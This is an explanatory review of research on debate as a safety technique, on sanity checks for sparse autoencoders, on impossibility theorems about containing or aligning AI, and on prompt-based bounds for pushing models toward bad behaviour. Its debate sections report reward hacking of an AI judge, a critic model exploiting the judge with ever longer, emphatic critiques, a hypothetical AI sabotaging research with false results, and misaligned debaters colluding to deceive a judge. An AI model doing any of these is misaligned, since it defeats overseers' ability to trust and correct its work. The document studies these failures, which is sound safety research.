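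Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders received similar interpretability scores for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. The scores fell to near chance in a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, so that there was nothing consistent to find. The test can therefore detect when there is no consistent pattern, but a high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

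Part of the reason may be that text already has the structure that the autoencoder is designed to find, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. If an input is a sum of a few directions, such as a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂), which is again a sum of a few directions. A random layer therefore preserves this structure, and Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even strengthen it.

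Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the network under study. They kept its directions, or the patterns that activate them, at or near random starting values, and trained the rest on the activity of the language model Gemma-2-2B. These crippled autoencoders scored nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
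|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of directions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also found, using artificial data, that an autoencoder can rebuild data fairly well without finding most of the directions used to create it. They built the data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading types of autoencoder on it. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found only three of the 3,200.

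There are reasonable answers to both papers. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find real features in trained models, and that their complaint is about average scores. A random network also does something to its input, even if it only passes it along, so an autoencoder that finds simple word-based features there may be describing the network correctly. Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct words activated each direction. This number grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if the features became more abstract, but not in random models. Earlier work had found that interpretability scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

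The partly random autoencoders can also learn more than their name suggests. In one version, each direction could turn during training as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. This allows a turn of about 37 degrees, enough for a direction that began at right angles to a true feature to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. This version matched the interpretability scores of ordinary autoencoders, but some of its success may come from real learning. The versions with completely fixed directions or activation patterns are better null baselines, although half of the autoencoder can still learn in those versions.

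### Which tests each programme has passed

These disputes suggest four rules for anyone who wants to show that a theory describes a trained network. Singular learning theory and causal abstraction have each followed some of them:

| Rule | Singular learning theory | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Run a null baseline | Not in the main ResNet experiment | Linear maps do fairly well, and flexible maps fail |
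| Test where the answer is known | Yes, on deep linear networks | Not in the experiments above, where the networks found their own solutions |
| Limit the flexibility of the mapping | Mostly, since the estimator has a few settings but no trained map | Only with linear maps |
| Predict before measuring | In part, for the direction of changes during training | In part, since the algorithm comes first but training fits the map to the swaps |

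A good null baseline removes what the theory is meant to detect and leaves everything else unchanged. A network with random weights suits causal abstraction because it has no learned algorithm. It would work less well for the ResNet experiment, because the learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and an untrained network isn't at one. A better comparison there would be a rival measure, such as an ordinary estimate of flatness, on the same trained networks.

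Tests with known answers can also be too easy. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier artificial tests of autoencoders typically used about twice as many directions as dimensions, while researchers who study language models use at least 32 times as many. For singular learning theory, success on linear networks doesn't show how the estimator behaves on networks with non-linear units. For causal abstraction, researchers could write an algorithm into a network's weights by hand and check that the method finds it and rejects other algorithms that give the same answers.

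The most informative next experiment for singular learning theory would test a numerical prediction. Researchers could take a small network with two known solutions, measure the loss and λ of each, and calculate how many examples the posterior should need to switch between them. They could then train many networks by ordinary gradient descent on datasets of different sizes and see at what size the switch happens. If the switch took ten times the predicted number of examples, the formula might still describe a Bayesian learner, but it would be a poor guide to the networks that people train.

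For causal abstraction, researchers could fit a linear map on sentences with half of the names, then write down what the model should answer after each swap in sentences with the other half. They could repeat the test on an untrained copy of the model, and with an algorithm they have good reason to think the model doesn't use. If the predictions held for the trained model but failed in both controls, that would be good evidence that the model tracks word order in the proposed way, at least for sentences like the one about the mango.

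## Do proofs about debate survive real judges and real models?

Singular learning theory and causal abstraction describe trained networks, whereas debate is a way of training them. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a less capable judge, and whichever one persuades the judge earns the reward. Theorems about debate therefore depend on the judge as well as the networks. If debate works, people could use it to supervise systems whose work they can't check directly.

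Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, weather and much else, but the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues consider an empirical claim.

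### What the 2018 theorem proves

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. A polynomial-time judge has the same kind of limit on its number of steps. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. PSPACE includes problems that such a judge seems unable to solve alone, such as finding out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

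The proof treats a debate as a formula. Let H be the judge, q the question, x a statement by Alice and y a reply by Bob. Alice wins a two-statement debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that she can say something to which Bob has no successful reply. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". By a standard result, any problem in PSPACE can take this form if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question.

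Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a huge question. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, so at least one count must be wrong. If she says four for 0–7 and three for 8–15, Bob challenges the second, and she has to split that range too. After four splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime, and the judge can check it. For the roughly 10⁶⁰ numbers below 2²⁰⁰, the debate takes only 200 splits.

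The judge's work is easy, but Bob has to know which half to challenge. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes would take him around 10³⁰ steps in the larger case. The theorem allows this because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues described the theorem as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. To apply it to real systems, someone would have to defend each of these matches:

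| In the theorem | In practice | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Two optimal players with unlimited computing power | Two copies of a trained model | Training gets close to optimal play, and the honest side can afford to find the flaw in a false argument |
| A fast algorithm that we choose to suit the problem | A person or a weaker model | The judge settles the last small dispute correctly, and debaters can't win by exploiting its biases |
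| A formal statement | A question in ordinary language | The question has a definite answer, and debaters can break it into smaller questions without changing what the words mean |

The second match is weaker than it may look, because nobody can choose a human judge to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for what one already believes. They thought debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability, and that only experiments could show whether people are above it.

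"AI Safety via Debate" includes an experiment in which the judge was a small neural network that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge then sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest player didn't have to commit to one false digit. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before every move and could check the judge's output for each. The result therefore shows that a poor judge can do well when play is close to optimal, but not that training would produce such play.

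### A thousand steps and one hidden flaw

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported trials in which people debated physics problems. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters at first won by being evasive or by using ambiguous words and deciding later what they had meant. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, they let a debater question one of the opponent's teammates, who had not seen how the argument developed. (An AI developer could question a saved copy of the model instead.)

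Barnes and Christiano had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. They show how to construct one in formal logic. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can defend each assertion in a similar way with a new statement. Every round doubles the number of assertions, giving 1,024 after ten rounds, and exactly one of them is always false.

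If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw that nobody can locate, a judge who checks one step will find the flaw 0.1% of the time, and a judge who checks 100 steps will find it 10% of the time. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw. If the judge checks 100 steps and all are correct, the probability of a flaw only drops from 50% to about 47%.

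The honest debater lacks computing power. Suppose the question is whether a 2,048-bit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but the dishonest one claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. If the honest debater could always tell which claim was false, they could find a factor in about 1,000 steps by repeatedly halving the search range. Much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that.

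Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to single out because honest arguments were also long and could also be ruined by one mistake. But these examples came from a small group of people. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

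The 2018 paper explicitly assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and several people had pointed out before the trials that optimal play might be too hard to compute. The trials made it much more plausible that the conclusion needs this assumption in ordinary debates, not just contrived ones. According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those with a full proof that a fast, randomized checker can verify.

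### What the newer theorems assume instead

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater also has limited time. Alice writes out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob looks for a wrong one. If there are 1,000 steps, Bob can read them all, and the judge only has to check the one he picks. This removes the problem of hidden flaws, but it adds the assumption that the full argument is short enough to write down.

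An AI debater may often be unable to write out its reasoning in a form that a human judge can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when the AI's calculation is short, the human-readable version may be too long to produce. If the length grows with the square, for instance, a calculation of 100,000 steps takes 10 billion steps to write out for a human. In software, the AI would have to document every part of a program in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance.

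*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to avoid writing everything down. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction right and loses if she gets it wrong.

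Suppose Alice divides an argument with one hidden flaw into ten parts. Bob says that the whole argument fails and that each part has a 10% chance of containing the flaw. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a sound part, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that part in the same way, his next error is at most 0.01, so she gains very little and Bob can win without finding the flaw.

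Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her gains from false answers small with a limited amount of extra computation. That limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about one billion for ten.

An honest Alice wins if we also assume that she can answer every subquestion correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

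An argument that presents 1,000 essential steps at once has a ρ of 1,000. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being the one that is wrong, the conclusion can fail every time. Alice can bring ρ down to 2 by repeatedly splitting the argument in half, but the theorem guarantees her an expected reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ten levels, that is 1/2,048. Bob has to keep her gains from lying below this, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the precision he needs, here by a factor of more than four million. Reading all 1,000 steps would be less work. The new protocol therefore mainly helps with arguments that have more evidence than they need, and it does little for long chains of reasoning in which every step is essential. If the only ways to break down a problem are unstable, the protocol rejects both true and false arguments.

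Apart from the questions about whether its assumptions fit real debates, the original version of this theorem was also wrong. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), but the proof needed the separate probability of each subclaim. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error.

Requiring stability may be unavoidable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that a closely related measure of sensitivity determines exactly which problems this kind of recursive debate can solve efficiently. The limit applies if the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers people give. A protocol that used some knowledge of how people reach their judgements might do better.

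*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can decide a problem, the number of queries the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. Doubling the length would add only a fixed number of queries. Human judging would then take much less time, but the result returns to the 2018 model, in which the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### The claims that a safety case would need

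A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a sketch of one for debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it through debate to be honest. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

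- The AI has become good at the debate game.
- An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

The theorems bear mainly on the second claim, and even there, experiments still need to show that human errors are not systematic enough for debaters to exploit, and that honest debaters with limited computing power can beat obfuscated arguments. The first claim depends on whether training explores enough strategies, since a model can't learn from a good move it never tries. The third depends on further training during deployment. The fourth depends on the AI's task and does not hold if a single bad action could cause a disaster.

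The list is useful because a critic can attack one claim at a time, but it is very different from the safety cases engineers write for aircraft or reactors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system at deployment, whereas established practice is to consider hazards throughout a system's life. This is a fair criticism of how people might use the sketch, but it doesn't change which of the four claims need evidence.

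### Does debate help the judge?

Most experiments have tested whether judges give more right answers after a debate, which is a simpler question than the ones the theorems address. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

The results up to 2024 depended heavily on who had access to the facts. Many experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the first short debates didn't significantly improve accuracy, but later ones did better. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, though, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters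 raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient way to imitate a gap in ability, but a debater who can quote the story has a kind of proof that a cleverer reasoner may lack.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a real gap in ability and tested for belief bias. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Across five experiments, 507 people chose a statement before and after reading the arguments.

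People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the debate group started below 50%, so tossing a coin the second time would also have raised its average accuracy. With around 100 people in each experiment, the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked about a related topic instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant.

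Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might resist bias better than one. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. Weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but voting didn't significantly help language models. When similar models discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, although the reverse was true in more varied groups.

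Results for single language models were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed significance. The threshold that the 2018 paper anticipated might explain the difference. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates about code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate was better than consultancy only when the judge was capable enough. Carro and colleagues, summarizing that research, add that the debaters have to be better than the judge at recognizing correct answers. Debate would then help only when the judge is neither too weak nor too strong.

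The gap also matters if AI keeps improving faster than its judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. All four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### What happened when researchers trained the debaters

A judge who does well on a fixed set of debates may do badly once the debaters have practised against that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where RLAIF means reinforcement learning with rewards from an AI judge. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the weaker Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. In the debate version, one debater, Alice, wrote a solution, the other, Bob, criticized it,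 and the judge decided whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was her share of eight votes, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed there:

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
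|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, which is only two percentage points. Debate's stability is probably worth more, because developers usually turn to an AI judge when they don't have the right answers, so they can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop there. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a round in which Alice answered Bob's criticism compensated for this.

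The same study provides some of the best evidence against a simple reading of the theorem. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words. They think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless someone restricts the players. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. A word limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

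The goal in the 2018 paper was for both debaters to end up telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and Kenton have a more modest aim. They plan to use only Alice's first answer, and they accept that Bob may lie as long as he makes that answer better. This is a sensible way to judge a training method, but it differs from the original goal. They also point out that debate is reliable only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, so two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to deceive the judge.

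These experiments show that debate can help. They also test one of the theorem's assumptions, that debaters can't exploit the judge, which failed until the researchers restricted Bob. The experiments don't test the assumptions about hidden flaws, because Bob and the judge could both see Alice's whole solution, and nobody had to choose a branch of a long argument.

### An attempt to test the assumptions themselves

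In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built a version of prover-estimator debate and compared its assumptions with what happened in training. They used QuALITY questions and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

| What the theory needs | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without steadily improving, even though the researchers trained it directly on accuracy |
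| The prover breaks claims down in a stable way | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support |
| Each side learns its best response to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its reward stayed near zero or below |
| The final judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the problem is structural and not a matter of scale. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator answered close to 50% for everything, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with each other. The theorem assumes that models can break down a question, so results from models that can't do this at all are little evidence about it. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the judge's answers, although in the theorem its reward is the exact opposite of the prover's,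 so their models were playing a somewhat different game. They acknowledge that their debates were shallow and that they didn't measure obfuscation, which is the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

Factoring would provide a cleaner test. Researchers could multiply two large primes, keep the factors secret, and reward Alice for convincing the judge that the product is prime. She would repeatedly split the range of possible factors and claim that no part contains one. After three or four splits, the researchers could act as the final judge, because they know the factors. They could also include real primes, where Alice's claims are true, as a control. A trained Bob should win on the products and lose on the primes, even though he can't find the factors. If he rejected Alice's claims in both cases, the protocol would be safe but useless for this problem, and if he accepted them in both,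 the obfuscated argument would have worked.

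## When does an impossibility theorem bind real systems?

People often read too much into impossibility theorems. A proof that no method works for every program, for instance, doesn't show that no method works for the program we build. Four questions help to work out how much such a theorem rules out:

1. What do the quantifiers cover? A result about every program, or about the worst case, may not apply to an ordinary one.
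2. Does some restricted class of systems or methods escape?
3. How large is the obstacle with real numbers in place of the constants?
4. Would the proof equally forbid something that people already do?

### A checker for every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that nobody can guarantee the containment of an AI far more intelligent than people. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Such problems are called undecidable.

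Suppose a program, Harm, could always tell correctly whether a given program will harm people when it runs on a given input. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts on I, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

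The proof is correct, but it shows only that every checker gets some program wrong. No single program defeats every checker. For example, a checker that answers "safe" to everything is right about every safe program. We couldn't rely on that checker's answers, though, so we want a proof of safety. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does limit proofs about single programs. For any consistent proof system that covers ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, there are safe programs whose safety the system can't prove, but developers don't have to build those programs.

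The theorem also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They require a strategy that stops the AI when it would cause harm and lets it run otherwise. A more cautious checker could refuse everything that it can't prove safe. It would reject some harmless programs but never accept a harmful one, and the theorem allows this. The Rust compiler already rejects programs that it can't prove free of certain memory errors, and programmers put up with the false alarms. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, we would have to accept a small but positive error rate, but they don't mention that all of the errors could be false alarms.

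They consider restricted classes of programs, but they think a superintelligence could not belong to one, because it would be written in a language that can express any program and its input would be the state of the world. The point about language is weak, because a language that can express unverifiable programs can also express verifiable ones. seL4, the verified kernel that withstood DARPA's attackers, is written mostly in C, which can express any program. The point about input is better, but it is Dickson's objection that nobody can describe the world accurately enough, and it doesn't depend on the halting problem.

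The busy beaver contest, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, shows what people can still do about an undecidable problem. The goal is to find the simple machine with n internal states that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No program can do this for every n. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the answer was known only for fewer than five states, and that attempts to analyse about 40 five-state machines had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a proof checked in Coq. The winner was the machine that had held the record since 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. It took decades to understand these machines, which are far simpler than any AI. That supports the worry that AI systems will be hard to analyse, though nobody had designed these machines to be easy to analyse.

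The theorem also applies to everyday technology. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, so the same reasoning covers people. They doubt that our practical confidence in phones would extend to a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might be able to do and not from the theorem, which applies to phones as well.

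*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that powerful enough AI models will be unpredictable. Even if they are, some facts about them may be easy to prove. For example, the developers of a strong chess program can make sure that its next move is legal, even though few people can predict what that move will be.

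### Programs that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) replies that these theorems are about arbitrary systems. It proposes starting with components that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, much as advocates of guaranteed safe AI propose. Halting is easy to preserve. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers always halts.

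Suppose a program must stop within a million steps and its input is 10 bits long. We can run it on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs and inspect every output. With a 1,000-bit input, which is only 125 characters of text, the same method needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰¹. The problem is still decidable, but this method would take far too much computation. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests about 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit. A computer doing 10¹⁸ runs per second could test 2⁸⁰ inputs in two weeks, which would cover every possible text of ten characters.

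A chatbot might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cap the answer's length. An AI agent calls the chatbot repeatedly, and capping each answer doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever finish, so the original problem returns. Melo and colleagues point out that using a counter to limit the whole run restores the guarantee.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid verifying the network at all. A judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output then satisfies the judge, whatever the network does, so the hard part is writing the judge. They accept that making alignment decidable doesn't achieve it, since a program can do plenty of harm and then halt. Safety doesn't require halting either. A traffic-light controller should run indefinitely, and we can still check it in principle because its memory is finite.

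Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that an algorithm can check any one finite system. He argues that this isn't enough, because an AI that rewrites itself could end up in any finite configuration, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no program can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. He adds that checking a single structure can be as hard as anything in PSPACE, which fits the calculation above. But the first argument again covers every configuration, with no limit on size. A data centre has limited memory, so it has finitely many possible configurations, and the obstacle is again the amount of computation needed to check them.

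Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification. It concerns an updater that turns each program into its next version and makes some safe programs unsafe. Under a few further conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next update will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. He concludes that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

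That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input, and the updater checks the program's answer to the input 0. If the answer is even, the next version adds 2 to every answer, and if it is odd, the next version never answers anything. This updater meets the theorem's conditions. It makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always answers 1, and a program that never answers stays that way. But if we start with a program that returns its input, the version after t updates returns its input plus 2t. Every version is safe, the proof takes one line, and no two versions behave alike.

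Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument to debate and other schemes in which one AI supervises another. He thinks any adequate supervisor of a general AI would itself be a general AI, and so just as hard to verify. The speed limiter is a counterexample for at least some properties, because it is far simpler than the network it overrides.

### How many bits agreement takes

The lower bounds that Aran Nayebi presented in 2026 at AAAI, a major AI conference, contain constants that can be checked, unlike arguments from undecidability.

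*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* treats alignment as a problem of communication. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages. They succeed if, for each task and each pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. In the worst case, any way of communicating needs at least on the order of

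M N² log(1/ε)

bits. An earlier version, by Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives an explicit constant of log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits for each task and pair of agents.

These agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. That strengthens an impossibility theorem, because anything a perfect reasoner can't do, an ordinary one can't do either. The usual complaint that the agents are idealized therefore doesn't weaken the theorem, and the four questions are a better test of whether it applies to real systems.

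The theorem applies to every method of communicating, but only for the hardest objectives and beliefs, since it begins with "There exist functions". It doesn't show that human values are among these hard cases. Agents who already share their beliefs and information don't need to exchange any messages.

Two restrictions reduce the communication needed for agreement. The first, which Nayebi recommends, is to have fewer objectives. In follow-up work he proposes a small set of them for corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. The second is to require fewer pairs of agents to agree. Nayebi has said that AI systems often don't need to agree with each other as long as they agree with us, in which case the communication grows with the number of agents, N, rather than with N².

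The numbers are smaller than the word "intractable" suggests. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the constant is about 5.6 bits. For 100 objectives, the bound is:

| Who has to agree | Minimum number of bits |
|---|---|
| One person and one AI | about 560 |
| Each of 8 billion people, with their own AI | about 4.5 trillion |
| Every pair among 8 billion people | about 2 × 10²² |

The middle row is about 560 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The last row is enormous, but most people don't think alignment requires everyone on Earth to agree about everything. The bound can become exponential if every state of the world needs its own objective, which makes M as large as D. The exponential then comes from the choice of M, because the bound is only linear in M.

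A stronger bound replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. It covers methods that first establish shared beliefs in a particular way, and then only if each bit shifts the evidence by at most a constant factor. The last of the four questions is useful here. Two doctors discussing a patient with 100 yes-or-no symptoms and test results face 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. With ν at 0.1, the bound is around 10²⁹ bits, yet doctors reach a shared view in minutes. Their beliefs must have a structure that the worst case lacks, or they must be using a different method. For example, if each doctor treated the symptoms and test results as independent, 100 probabilities would fully describe that doctor's beliefs.

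Nayebi's most dramatic figure is an upper bound on the number of operations one particular method would need. For two agents with limited computing power and very loose tolerances, one of his formulas gives a number with about 19 trillion digits. The formula doesn't rule out a faster method, so the figure isn't a lower bound on the operations the task requires.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* also claims that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. The supporting theorem is about agents that learn by random sampling, which need about a billion samples to notice something that happens once in a billion times. The paper sensibly recommends searching for dangerous cases directly. To get a bound exponential in D, the paper considers agents whose beliefs differ by only about e^(−D). If D is 1,000, that is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Because scores lie between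 0 and 1, the agents' expected scores before they receive any private information would differ by no more than about that amount, well within any practical tolerance.

A forum commenter raised a different objection, that needing many bits is less of a problem if developers do most of the alignment during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. The text might already determine human values almost completely, so developers would only have to supply a short pointer to them. Nayebi answered that building the pointer means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter agreed but said that 30 trillion tokens supply about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

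Both are right, but the commenter's point matters more in practice. Text is fairly predictable, with about 3 bits of information per token, so those 30 trillion tokens carry closer to 10¹⁴ bits. That is still about 20 times the figure in the middle row of the table. But nobody has shown that those bits include the information needed to determine what people value, because what people write is only partial evidence of that.

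The model also doesn't represent alignment faithfully, because its agents agree only about how well things will turn out according to a given objective. An AI could agree with its user that a plan has a 30% chance of killing someone and carry it out anyway.

### Theorems aimed at language models

In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues introduced behaviour expectation bounds, which concern how far prompts can push a language model towards bad behaviour. Roughly, Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. If the bad part has any weight at all and produces recognisably different text, a long enough prompt can make the model behave badly. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs.

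As a simplified example, suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a billion, and every line of the attacker's prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. After 30 lines, the odds in favor of the bad part have grown by a factor of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so the two parts are about equally likely. If training reduced the initial weight to one in a billion billion, the attacker would need only 60 lines.

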